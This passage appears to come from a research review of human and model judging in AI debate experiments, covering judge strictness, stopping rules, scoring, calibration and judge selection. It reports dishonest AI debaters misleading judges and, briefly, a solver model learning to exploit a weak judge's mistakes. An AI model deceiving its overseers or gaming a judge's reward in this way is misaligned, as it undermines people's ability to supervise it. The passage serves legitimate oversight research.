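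Judges have reason to be strict because strong debaters rarely say false things by accident. As the honest debater's error rate approaches zero, a single exposed falsehood becomes conclusive evidence of dishonesty. Strictness also affects later debates, because if judges forgive exposed lies, a system trained on their verdicts learns that lying is worth trying. Irving and colleagues note that a debater who expects to lose has a reason to gamble, and lying is one way to do so. A wrong verdict in one debate may be acceptable if it helps make later debaters honest.

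The harm is greater when debaters can make honest mistakes. In a debate about "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater said that some stolen emeralds were already on Jupiter. The opponent quoted the story to show that they had been on Mars. The honest debater admitted having read too quickly and argued that the mistake did not help the other side. The judge, who had already doubted one of this debater's quotes, called it the second "flat-out lie" and gave the wrong answer a 90% probability, even though the opponent had admitted having no direct evidence of the alleged plot to steal the emeralds. Punishing an admitted mistake as if it were a lie teaches debaters to stop admitting mistakes. Michael and colleagues also saw a dishonest debater persuade a judge that a true statement was a lie.

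The 2018 paper describes two ways to soften the rule. Debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. Or a different agent could speak at each step, so that no agent has to defend a predecessor's mistake. This second approach would require the judge to rate individual statements, which may be harder than judging the whole debate. Michael and colleagues expect penalties for exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve.

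### The case of "Stalemate in Space"

In at least one New York debate, the honest debater lied on purpose. The question was about Evelyn, who infiltrates the household of Perat, an enemy commander who can probe minds. Debater A argued for the wrong answer, that Perat manipulated her after probing her true consciousness, and Debater B for the correct one, that he trusted her because she had fooled him.

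In the opening statements, Debater A quoted a passage in which Evelyn dances for Perat while he keeps his probe on her mind, and Debater B quoted one in which he accepts her at face value because of her false memories. The judge's credence in the correct answer fell from 50% to 35%.

A then said that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her own father, Lord Kane, and quoted the shooting. B replied with strong evidence on the actual question. Right after A's line about the dance, the story says the probe was not hard to elude. But B also claimed another woman had killed Kane. The judge moved to 75% for B and asked who the killer was.

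The next round was mostly about this dispute. Debater A quoted text that placed Evelyn on the balcony with Perat before the killing, and B insisted that she had only watched. The judge noticed that A had still given no evidence about her "true consciousness" and had never answered the point about eluding the probe. The judge also wondered whether B seemed better only because B spoke second. The judge's credence in the correct answer fell to 33%.

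In the last round, B tried to prove that the other woman existed by quoting a later remark about a female prisoner. The judge objected that this did not show she was on the balcony, wrote that A's proof was better, and ended up assigning 99% probability to the wrong answer.

The judge correctly saw that B's account of the killing had failed, but mistakenly let that dispute decide a different question. Evelyn could have fired the shot and still have fooled Perat, so B could have admitted the shooting and argued that it proved nothing about whether he trusted her. A judge who reread the question would have seen that A had not answered B's best evidence. Even under a strict rule against lies, a vote for A would have penalized B's conduct, and that is no reason to be 99% sure of A's answer.

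### Why the error tables do not identify bad habits

The tables describe only failures. Learning whether a behaviour makes judges err also requires knowing how often it occurs when they are right.

The published percentages don't show whether inattention, meaning that a judge missed a clear argument, predicts wrong decisions. The New York coders found it in 9 of the roughly 24 debates that judges got wrong, and judges got about 130 right. If judges also missed a clear argument in 10% of the debates they got right, inattentive judges were wrong 41% of the time and the others 11%, and inattention would be a serious warning sign. If they missed one in 38% of those debates, both groups were wrong 16% of the time, and inattention would not help predict errors.

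Some correct decisions also involve behaviour that looks like error. Michael and colleagues printed five randomly chosen debates between people, four of which the judges got right. In one, about "The Five Hells of Orion", the judge reasoned that a prisoner would not feel excited and put 99% on the right answer after a single round. In another, about "The Princess and the Physicist", the judge voted against the dishonest debater partly because of annoying emojis, "even if" that debater turned out to be the honest one. If these judges had been wrong, a coder might well have tagged them for intuition and superficial judgment. Four transcripts are too few to estimate a rate, but they give the objection some support.

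The same gap affects the debaters' errors. Honest debaters probably also overlooked good quotes in many debates they won. The 46% and 67% show how often weak evidence accompanied a wrong decision. Until someone counts the wins with overlooked quotes, we can't tell how many decisions better evidence would have changed.

### What the released transcripts could show

Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset, so other researchers could do the missing count of how often each behaviour occurs in right and wrong decisions. They would need to define each behaviour without reference to the outcome, for example as "relied on an expectation that no quote supported" rather than "misled by intuition", which can only apply to a wrong decision. Two coders should then read all the debates without knowing the correct answers and report how often they agree, which neither original error analysis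 does.

The participants' feedback forms are a useful supplement. After every session, debaters rated the factual accuracy of both sides, the judge rated how compelling each side's evidence was, and everyone rated the soundness of the judge's reasoning. But they filled in the forms after learning the right answer, which probably influenced their ratings.

Comparing 24 debates that judges decided wrongly with 130 they decided correctly would reveal only large differences. For a behaviour that occurs in about 30% of debates, the gap would have to be nearly 30 percentage points for a study of this size to detect it four times out of five. Adding the debates with GPT-4 would raise the number of wrong decisions to about 43 and lower the detectable gap to roughly 22 points.

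Judges recorded a credence after every round, which gives a finer measure. The 154 debates between people contain about 415 rounds. A researcher could mark the rounds in which a debater exposed a falsehood, ignored a point or produced a decisive quote, and check whether the judge then moved towards or away from the correct answer. Rounds within a debate are not independent, so they provide less information than 415 separate debates would, but they include the many cases in which a judge wavered and still decided correctly.

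Even a clear pattern would not prove that the behaviour caused the errors, since a confusing story could make a judge both inattentive and wrong. Researchers could test the rule about lies directly by telling half of the judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie and the other half to weigh the lie with everything else, then comparing their accuracy on the same transcripts. To test whether strictness also makes debaters more honest, they would have to tell debaters the rule before the debates begin.

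## Deciding when to stop

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges decided for themselves when to stop. In about a third of the debates between human debaters that they judged incorrectly, they stopped too early for either debater to answer the reasoning behind their verdict. Under the scoring rule, another round would have lowered their score very little, so the small penalty alone was not enough to prevent early stopping.

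### What another round costs

At the end of a session, the judge received

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. The scores ranked the judges on a leaderboard. They did not affect pay, which was hourly.

The logarithm is zero for a judge who puts 100% on the correct answer and negative for everyone else. Each halving of the probability lowers the score by one point, so 50% on the correct answer scores −1, 25% scores −2 and 1% scores −6.64. This is a proper scoring rule, so judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

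The second part is the turn penalty. Without it, a judge could keep asking questions until the debaters had quoted the whole story, and would then know as much as they did. The penalty makes this never worthwhile. A judge who starts at 50% can gain at most one point by becoming certain, and the penalty for 20 rounds cancels that gain. The quotes in 20 rounds cover at most 36% of an average story. The penalty doesn't apply to debaters, because Michael and colleagues feared that a debater who expected to lose would argue badly to end the debate sooner.

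(An appendix to the study counts every round, including the first, and most of the published average scores fit that version better. Since every debate has a first round, the difference does not affect the decision to continue.)

Suppose a judge is 90% sure, and is right 90% of the time when this sure. The judge's expected score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ −0.47.

At 92% the expected score is −0.40. The gain of 0.07 is more than the 0.05 penalty for a round. Michael and colleagues set the penalty on this basis, expecting judges to continue until they were either very confident or fairly sure that more debate would be useless.

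This calculation overstates the benefit of another round. A judge at 90% can't count on reaching 92%, because the next round may also lower their confidence. A judge who expected to be at 92% on average after the next round should already be at 92%. If the round is equally likely to move the judge to 92% or to 88%, the expected score rises by only 0.003. To be worthwhile, a round with equal chances of moving the judge up or down has to move a judge at 90% by about eight percentage points, and a judge at 50% by about 13.

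The judge should ask whether the next round could seriously change their mind. Imagine a judge who is 90% confident in one side and thinks the other side probably has no good reply. Eight times out of nine, the reply is weak and the judge's confidence rises to 95%, but one time in nine it is good enough to lower that confidence to 50%. The round will most likely just confirm what the judge already thinks, but it still raises the expected score by 0.10, twice the penalty for another round.

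When a judge is 99% confident in one of two answers, even a round that settled the question would add only 0.08 bits of information on average. Stopping there is reasonable if the judge is right 99% of the time at that confidence, but an overconfident judge will underestimate how much each further round could add.

### What the rounds were worth in practice

To measure how much judges learned per round, Michael and colleagues subtracted the logarithm of a judge's initial credence in the correct answer from the logarithm of the final credence, then divided the difference by the number of rounds. The result is in bits, as is the score.

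| | Rounds (mean ± standard deviation) | Bits gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 4.0 ± 2.4 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 3.8 ± 2.6 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 4.2 ± 3.8 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

The average round gained judges more than the 0.05 penalty for hearing it only in debates between people. That average covers the rounds judges chose to hear, so we can't tell from it how much they would have gained from one more.

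A judge who heard nothing and gave each answer 50% would have scored −1, better than the average judge in the other three conditions. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the turn penalty, but the penalty is only part of the reason. Without it, the average score in human consultancies is still between −1.04 and −1.09, depending on whether the first round counts. Judges chose the correct answer in 74% of those sessions, but a few confident mistakes can outweigh many confident successes. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores 5.6 points lower than one who gives each answer 50%, and needs almost six correct decisions at 99% to make up the difference.

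The study also calls debate more efficient than consultancy, at 68% of the length. That figure matches the ratio of rounds, but the two debaters together wrote more per round, about 1,319 characters against a consultant's 1,004. The average debate was therefore roughly 3,600 characters long and the average consultancy 4,000, so the saving in reading time was probably closer to a tenth than a third.

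### Early endings and last-minute swings

Of the roughly 24 debates between people that judges got wrong, 25% ended after a single round. Another 8% ended with what Michael and colleagues call a last-minute swing, in which the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate. Both were less common among the consultancies that judges got wrong, at 8% and 4% respectively.

A judge who stops after one round gives up the main advantage debate has over hearing two separate cases, because neither opening statement responds to the other. A last-minute change of mind has a similar problem, since nobody has had a chance to challenge the judge's new reason.

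Michael and colleagues illustrate the early ending with a debate about the story "The Avenger", in which the narrator, Robert, has killed a man named Peter. The question was what readers can understand about the opening scene by the end of the story. The correct answer was that Robert, despite being logical, feels emotional about the killing. The wrong one was that cold logic had won him over completely. The honest debater quoted the opening, where Robert feels empty and has a tear on his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted him calling himself "a being of logic" who does not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love.

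After objecting that the honest debater relied on early information, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer and ended the debate. The judge admitted that deciding in the first round was unusual, but thought there was "likely to be no follow up".

The debate left plenty to follow up. The honest debater could have replied that a question about the opening scene calls for evidence from that scene. The dishonest debater had not seen the quote about the tear and would have had to explain it. This would have been awkward because, by that debater's own summary, the story jumps back in time after the opening, so Robert's speech about logic comes before the killing and the tear comes after it.

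Michael and colleagues describe the verdict as "highly confident", but the judge was only 70% sure. Stopping at that point was a mistake, because a judge who is 70% sure expects to score −0.88, hardly better than a coin flip, and has a lot to gain from hearing more.

As with the other judge errors, the effect of stopping after one round on accuracy depends on how many correct decisions also came that early, which the study doesn't report. Given the mean and standard deviation in the table, anywhere up to about 30% of debates could have ended after one round. If 10% did, judges got around 39% of them wrong, compared with 13% of the longer debates. If 30% did, judges got 13% of them wrong, which is slightly better than in the longer debates. Even if an extra round had corrected every error that followed an early ending or a last-minute swing, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%.

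### When long questioning pays

The scores below come from applying the same rule to the sessions whose full transcripts Michael and colleagues published, with a penalty for every round after the first.

| Session | Rounds | Final credence in the correct answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Cool War", debate between people | 3 | 99% | −0.11 |
| "Muck Man", consultancy with a person | 9 | 90% | −0.55 |
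| "The Cool War", debate between copies of GPT-4 | 7 | 65% | −0.92 |
| Coin flip, no debate | 0 | 50% | −1.00 |
| "The Avenger", debate between people | 1 | 30% | −1.74 |
| "The Cool War", consultancy with a person | 11 | 40% | −1.82 |

The "Muck Man" judge lost 0.40 points for eight extra rounds but still scored well above a coin flip. The judge began with 55% credence in the correct answer, which then moved between 25% and 50% over the first six rounds. Stopping after the sixth, at 35%, would have given a score of −1.76. In the next two rounds, the judge pressed for the missing text between two quotes, and the credence rose to 90%.

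The judge then requested a ninth round, at a penalty of 0.05 points, set out the reasoning so far and asked the consultant whether anything was missing. The reply contained nothing new, and the judge's credence stayed at 90%. The extra round did not help, but the judge could not have known that beforehand, and the "Avenger" judge skipped this check. The judge of the "Cool War" debate also waited after changing sides. This judge moved to 60% on the correct answer after the second round, asked for a third and finished at 99%.

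However, questioning for longer does not guarantee a better score. The judge who questioned the "Cool War" consultant for eleven rounds scored worse than the one who decided "The Avenger" after one. In the GPT-4 debate on the same story, the judge started at 60% on the correct answer and spent six extra rounds asking for evidence while both sides kept returning to the same two quotes. The judge gave up at 65%, remarking that the debate was "circular at this point", and would have scored better by stopping at the start.

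Unlike these two, the "Muck Man" judge had found a specific gap in the text that the consultant was able to fill. Finding such a gap may be a useful sign that another round is worthwhile, though Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts for their interest and call the "Muck Man" outcome atypical of consultancies. In their feedback sessions, participants similarly advised judges to consider ending with low confidence if GPT-4's answers contain little information.

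### Why judges stopped early, and how to prevent it

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped early because another round took time and effort that were not reflected in their score. The transcripts offer some support. One judge ended a debate complaining that it had "taken too long", and the "Muck Man" judge apologised for dragging things out. Participants could take their turns whenever they logged in, so a debate could last for days. The "Cool War" judge had to correct a misreading from the week before. Since judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored, a slightly better place on the leaderboard may not have seemed worth returning to a story they had partly forgotten.

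The researchers propose requiring at least one more round after the opening statements, requiring one after the judge changes sides, or rewarding accuracy more. They did not test any of these.

Increasing the reward for accuracy is the option least certain to work. Doubling the points for accuracy has the same effect on the judge's choice as halving the turn penalty, which was already small. If judges stop mainly because of tedium, the reward has to be something they value more than their time, such as money. A compulsory round doesn't depend on judges wanting to continue, but it can't make a bored judge read carefully, and it wastes the time of a judge who is rightly certain. The rule about changing sides takes up less of judges' time because it applies only when a judge has just shown that their opinion can change.

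To measure the benefit of an extra round, researchers could record the judge's verdict when the judge ends a debate, run one more round anyway and ask again. Comparing the two verdicts would show how many wrong decisions the extra round corrects and how many right ones it reverses. Neither the judge nor the debaters should know in advance which debates will continue, because they might behave differently in the round before.

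### Fixing the number of rounds

Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds instead of letting the judge decide when to stop, partly because the New York judges had stopped too early. A fixed length prevents early endings, but the third round may still change the judge's mind when neither debater can respond. Debaters also know which round is the last, so a dishonest one can save a false claim for it.

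The annotators did not seem eager to stop sooner. None of the 16 who answered the survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Khan and colleagues did not try longer debates with human judges, so we don't know whether more rounds would have helped.

With model judges, they did run debates and consultancies of up to six rounds, on 400 questions. As noted earlier, extra rounds helped in consultancy but not in debate. Debate gave its best results after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high in later rounds, but that of weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo fell markedly after the second. As consultancies went on, judges lost trust in both honest and dishonest consultants, but losing trust in the dishonest ones mattered more to accuracy.

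Khan and colleagues conclude from the debate result that dishonest debaters become more persuasive to model judges as the rounds go on, but another of their measurements suggests the opposite. Before each round, a copy of GPT-4-Turbo rated the candidate arguments by how likely they were to convince a judge. Its ratings fell from round to round for the dishonest side and rose for the honest side. However, it compared each candidate with a stock reply instead of the opponent's real argument, so the ratings may miss how well the two sides answered each other. In either case, results from a weak model that loses track of a long transcript are poor evidence about how people judge debates.

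More recent studies with model judges differ on whether extra rounds help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model deciding whether each solution was correct. When they weakened the judge further, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes sooner, but letting the solver reply to the criticism offset this. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference.

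### Longer arguments and more time to read

Longer arguments can also give a judge more material. In one pilot, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, using 32 questions and 578 human judgments. They don't discuss the two results separately, but accuracy in all their static debates between GPT-4 models was between 86% and 92%, so tripling the length changed accuracy by at most six points. If the judgments were split evenly between the two lengths and between debate and consultancy, the margin of error on that comparison is about seven points, so the pilot could easily have missed a useful gain. In the survey shortly before, nine of the 16 annotators said longer arguments made debates easier to judge, and six said length made no difference.

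In a later pilot, Khan and colleagues tested whether debate had beaten consultancy merely because two debaters write more than one consultant does. They gave the consultant twice as many words per round as each debater, and debate still did better.

In a tournament where debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, Khan and colleagues found that longer arguments were generally more persuasive to the GPT-4-Turbo judge. They also found that model judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, so they limited debaters to 150 words per round. Kenton and colleagues saw the same bias during training. Without a limit, the critic's statements grew longer until the critic won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error.

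It is unclear whether people share this bias, but they do get tired. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words to keep its human judges attentive.

It is still unclear how much time people need to read a debate. A search for work published since 2025 found no study that randomly assigned human judges different reading times, and Parrish and colleagues gave every judge in their one-turn study the same 90-second limit. More time might help judges avoid one of their most common errors, overlooking a clear argument or key evidence. Recording how long judges take would not show whether extra time helps, because confusing debates take longer to read and are also harder to judge. The slowest judges could therefore be wrong most often even if the extra time helped them.

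## Stating confidence

Some debates never settle the question, and a judge who must name a winner can only guess. Stating a probability lets the judge show that the verdict is a guess. Michael and colleagues hope this will let debate "fail gracefully". When the arguments are too complex to follow, the judge may not find the truth, but should at least avoid becoming confident in the wrong answer.

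This works only if judges are well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. In both main studies, people judging debates with moderate confidence were right more often than they expected. The results differ for verdicts near certainty, where the New York judges were overconfident.

### Why uncertain verdicts are useful

The judge of the "Cool War" consultancy put 60% on the wrong answer and suspected that evidence was hidden. The judge of "Stalemate in Space" put 99% on the wrong answer. An accuracy figure counts both verdicts equally as errors, although only the first judge indicated that the verdict might be wrong.

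The difference also matters if verdicts are used to train debaters. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge gives the wrong answer a 60% probability, the dishonest debater scores 0.58 points more than the honest one. At 99%, the lead is 6.63 points, more than eleven times as large. A system trained on these scores would therefore learn most from the lies that left the judge most certain.

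An uncertain verdict can also lead to further checking. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes this use for language-model judges, which tend to be overconfident. If their confidence were reliable, people would need to review only the doubtful cases. Michael and colleagues suggest a stricter fallback, in which judges decide a debate only when one side has positively proved its answer. This loses some of the power of the 2018 proposal, in which an opponent's failure to refute a claim can count as evidence.

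### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, for example 60–70% and 90–100%, and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts.

Suppose a judge gives 10 verdicts at 65% confidence and gets 7 right, a gap of 5 points. The judge gives another 30 at 95% and gets 24 right, or 80%, a gap of 15 points. The ECE is

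(10 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.15) / 40 = 0.125.

A judge can have a low ECE without having learned anything. Someone who always says 50% and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. Counting the credences from every round, the New York debates between copies of GPT-4 had the lowest ECE of the four conditions, apparently because so many of the credences were between 50% and 60%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A correct verdict at 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A judge who gives ten verdicts at 90% and gets nine right averages 0.09. With seven right, the average is 0.25, the same as if the judge had said 50% every time.

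Unlike ECE, the Brier score also reflects accuracy. A judge who always says 78% and is right 78% of the time scores 0.17, while one who always says 88% and is right 88% of the time scores 0.11. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a lower Brier score does not by itself show better calibration.

### Why a logarithmic score rewards true beliefs

The New York judges' own score was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus the turn penalty. Suppose a judge believes that answer A is 70% likely and reports a probability p for it. Leaving out the penalty, which is the same whatever the judge reports, the expected score is

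0.7 × log₂(p) + 0.3 × log₂(1 − p).

| Reported probability of A | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.88 |
| 90% | −1.10 |
| 99% | −2.00 |

Honesty is best here, and the same holds for any belief q. Reporting p instead of q changes the expected score, up to a constant factor, by

q × ln(p/q) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The natural logarithm of a number x is at most x − 1, and equals it only when x is 1. The first term is therefore at most p − q, and the second at most q − p. These bounds add up to zero, so a false report, where p differs from q, always lowers the expected score.

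Some plausible scoring rules reward judges for overstating their confidence. If judges earned p points for putting probability p on the correct answer, a judge who is 70% sure of one of two answers would expect 0.3 + 0.4p points from putting probability p on it, and would do best by claiming certainty.

Only the final credence counted towards the score, and the debaters could see the earlier ones. A judge who wanted better evidence could therefore exaggerate a doubt in an earlier round without a scoring penalty, although Michael and colleagues argue that the rule also gives judges no reason to misstate their beliefs in those rounds. If some judges did exaggerate, the calibration curves, which use the credences from every round, would partly reflect tactics.

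### How well calibrated the New York judges were

For final verdicts, the ECE was 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with a person. With GPT-4 as the expert, it was 0.16 in debate and 0.17 in consultancy.

Some of this error is due to chance. Random gaps between confidence and accuracy add to the ECE whichever direction they go, so even perfectly calibrated judges have an ECE above zero in a small sample. If verdicts were spread evenly over five bins from 50% to 100%, such judges would have an average ECE of about 0.06 over 154 debates and 0.07 over 96 consultancies. The smaller consultancy sample therefore explains little of the difference between debate and consultancy, but Michael and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure.

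The calibration curves show that below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Between 90% and 100%, they were overconfident in all four conditions.

In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, when they should have been right at least 95% of the time. Their near-certainty was also little help in telling which verdicts to trust, since judges were right in 84% of all these debates.

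The logarithmic score heavily penalizes overconfidence at this level. Raising stated confidence from 95% to 99% gains 0.06 points if the judge is right and loses 2.32 if the judge is wrong, so it improves the average score only for a judge who is right more than 97.5% of the time. A judge who is right 88% of the time loses an average of 0.23 points by doing this, more than the penalty for four extra rounds.

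Disputable questions may be part of the problem. After each session, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They rated it evenly disputable 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would agree with the official answer only about 92.5% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because people can sometimes guess the intended answer even when they disagree with it. A careful judge should also notice when a question is disputable and state 99% confidence only when the question is clear.

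### How well calibrated Khan and colleagues' judges were

Khan and colleagues found lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy and took this as a sign of better calibration, but debate's higher accuracy would have lowered the scores anyway. Scores also varied less between judges in debate, mainly because some judges coped much better than others with a dishonest consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* likewise found that Brier scores improved after debate and worsened after consultancy.

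The calibration curves are better evidence, and they show that judges were underconfident in both static and interactive debates. The accuracy of low-confidence verdicts in static debates also suggests underconfidence. Removing every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Since overall accuracy was about 88%, judges must have been right on about 77% of the removed verdicts, though their stated confidence in these was only 55% to 70%. With about 83 removed verdicts, the margin of error is around nine points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

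By contrast, the language model GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when judging the same transcripts. Its confidence sometimes stayed above 98% even when swapping the order of the two answers reversed its verdict.

### Why the studies disagree about overconfidence

The studies agree that people judging debates were underconfident when they stated confidence below 90%. The studies disagree only about the top of the scale, where the two groups of judges worked under different rules.

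Khan and colleagues' judges stated confidence in steps of five points, up to 95%, while the New York judges could go up to 99%. A cap limits how overconfident judges can appear, but it cannot explain all of the disagreement. Even if every New York verdict above 95% had been recorded as 95%, those judges would still have been right only 88% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also barred judges from answering 50%, so an undecided judge had to claim at least 55%. This rule would produce slight overconfidence at the bottom of the scale, but the judges were still underconfident.

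Choosing when to stop may have made the New York judges look more overconfident. If the evidence justifies 85% but judges' credences vary between 75% and 95% from round to round, a judge who stops on reaching 95% records the highest value, while one who must answer after the third round records 85% on average. The New York curves also include earlier rounds, but a judge who had passed 90% often had little reason to continue, so many of the highest credences were probably final ones.

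Other differences should have made the New York judges more cautious. Their screen showed the score they would receive if either answer proved correct, so a judge entering 99% could see the penalty for being wrong. They also received feedback throughout, unlike Khan and colleagues' judges. The New York judges were still overconfident, which suggests that seeing the penalty is not enough to prevent overconfidence, at least when the score affects only a place on a leaderboard.

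Stronger dishonest debaters could also lead judges to make more confident mistakes. But the New York judges were overconfident above 90% when GPT-4 debated too, so the student debaters' skill can't be the only cause. Clearer questions may have helped the judges in Khan and colleagues' study. The researchers kept only questions that every careful reader had called answerable and unambiguous, then checked each by hand. The judges had also received calibration training. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. To test this, researchers could give judges the same transcripts and vary only the confidence scale, or only the freedom to stop.

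### Accepting only confident verdicts

Even a badly calibrated judge can be useful if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Researchers can then accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and set the rest aside. How much this helps varies widely between studies.

| Study | Confidence required | Verdicts kept | Accuracy of all verdicts | Accuracy of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debates | 95% | Not reported | 84% | 88% |
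| Khan and colleagues, static debates | 75% | 65% | About 88% | 94% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 75 out of 100 | Not reported | 61.3% | 74.0% |
| The same study | 85 out of 100 | 27.6% | 61.3% | 75.0% |

The judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* read debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. They rated their confidence on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"), so a rating of 75 does not mean that a judge expected to be right 75% of the time. Raising the confidence threshold from 75 to 85 hardly improved accuracy. The published percentages are consistent with 60 verdicts at the higher threshold, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points.

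A confidence threshold separates good verdicts from bad ones only if judges become confident for reasons connected with the truth, and debaters can sway judges in other ways. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten the arguments of one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon or hiding a logical fallacy. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side.

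Judges also chose correctly more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% of debates) than when it spoke second (41%). If such influences also make judges more confident, some of the resulting errors will pass a confidence threshold. This risk may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one language model.

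Setting verdicts aside also has drawbacks. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, a 75% confidence threshold would discard more than a third of the verdicts, most of them correct. The questions left undecided are likely to include the hardest ones, where supervision matters most. Someone still has to decide them, perhaps after further rounds of debate or by pooling the confidence of several judges.

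### Training judges to state confidence

Khan and colleagues first tried to teach calibration by showing judges an overall score during the 24 training sessions. The score was based on the quadratic rule, which uses the same squared distances as the Brier score. Like the logarithmic score, this rule rewards judges for reporting what they actually believe. A judge who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they claim certainty. But the judges found the score confusing, and many concluded that the best strategy was to give the most extreme answer every time.

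Their experience may have encouraged this mistake. A judge who is right 88% of the time and always says 95% has an average squared error of 0.111, compared with 0.106 for always saying 88%. That difference is too small to notice over 24 questions. The training questions also came from an easier set, on which extreme answers would usually have been right.

The team spent another week selecting the better judges, then removed the score and instead told the remaining judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence. Each of them also completed a calibration game on Metaculus, a forecasting website, which took one to two hours and was paid at their normal rate.

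It is unclear whether the game helped. Every judge played it, so there was no control group, and the judges received new instructions at the same time. The game and the instructions may have made judges too cautious, which would fit their later underconfidence. The selection week offers a rough comparison because it came before the game, but the judges also gained practice afterwards, and the debaters changed. A proper test would assign only half of the judges to the game.

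Researchers can also correct judges' stated confidence without retraining them. If past verdicts given with 65% confidence were right 77% of the time, researchers can read the next 65% as 77%. This correction requires questions with known answers and may fail when the subject changes or the debaters become more persuasive. Michael and colleagues recommend calibration training with continuous feedback for people whose verdicts will train an AI judge. They also recommend further tests of whether these people's confidence stays reliable on very hard questions and in unfamiliar subjects.

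## Choosing, training and pooling judges

Among the people these studies recruited, the choice of judge mattered less in debate than in consultancy. Pooling several people's judgments of the same question removed more than half of the errors in debate. The effect of training is unknown because no study compared trained judges with untrained ones.

### Debaters who judge, and paid annotators

Michael and colleagues drew their judges and debaters from the same 19 people. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, each with at least a year of competitive experience. Six belonged to the research team, and three of those had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Someone who judged one session might argue for a wrong answer in the next, so the judges knew first-hand how a dishonest debater picks quotes.

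They also got a lot of feedback. They saw the correct answer after every session, and leaderboards ranked their average scores as judge, honest debater and dishonest debater. The group met to review debates that had gone wrong, but only after everyone had finished with the story, so that nobody learned an answer too early. The researchers gave this much feedback because they wanted to see how debate works when debaters and judges have had time to find good strategies, and they could collect only a limited number of debates. They note that a debate system in real use may not be able to offer such feedback.

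Khan and colleagues hired 30 annotators through Pareto, a company that recruits by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. The annotators had to be fluent in English and good at general reasoning. They spent the first week on 24 easy training questions about articles from the magazine *Slate*, and saw the correct answer after each one. The main test used hard questions about science fiction. In the second week, the annotators judged 24 hard questions, and the researchers used the results to cut the group to 21. The researchers showed them no correct answers after the first week, to limit learning during the experiment.

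### Selecting judges without an answer key

Khan and colleagues trained their judges on easy questions with known answers. They decided against testing judges on hard questions and keeping the best scorers, because researchers hope to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows. No such test is possible for those questions, but easy ones will still be available for training.

The team selected judges by how often each annotator agreed with the group's consensus and how well they explained their verdicts in writing. It removed the bottom quarter for agreement and anyone whose explanations it had rated "low". Nine of the 30 annotators left in total, and seven or eight of them were in that bottom quarter, so the explanations can have excluded only one or two more. The team then looked at the correct answers and found that ranking the annotators by accuracy gave nearly the same order as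 ranking them by agreement.

Agreement can stand in for accuracy because good judges tend to converge on the right answer. Suppose a judge is right with probability p, the consensus is right with probability c, and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c).

More accurate judges agree with the consensus more often, as long as the consensus is right more than half the time. For example, if the consensus is right 95% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with it 86% of the time, and a judge with 70% accuracy agrees with it 68% of the time.

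The method fails if most of the group believes a persuasive lie, because a judge who rejects it then looks unreliable. A team working on questions without known answers could not run the check that reassured Khan and colleagues. Twenty-four questions is also a small test. For a judge who agrees with the consensus 80% of the time in the long run, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so chance may have decided the outcome for some judges near the cut-off.

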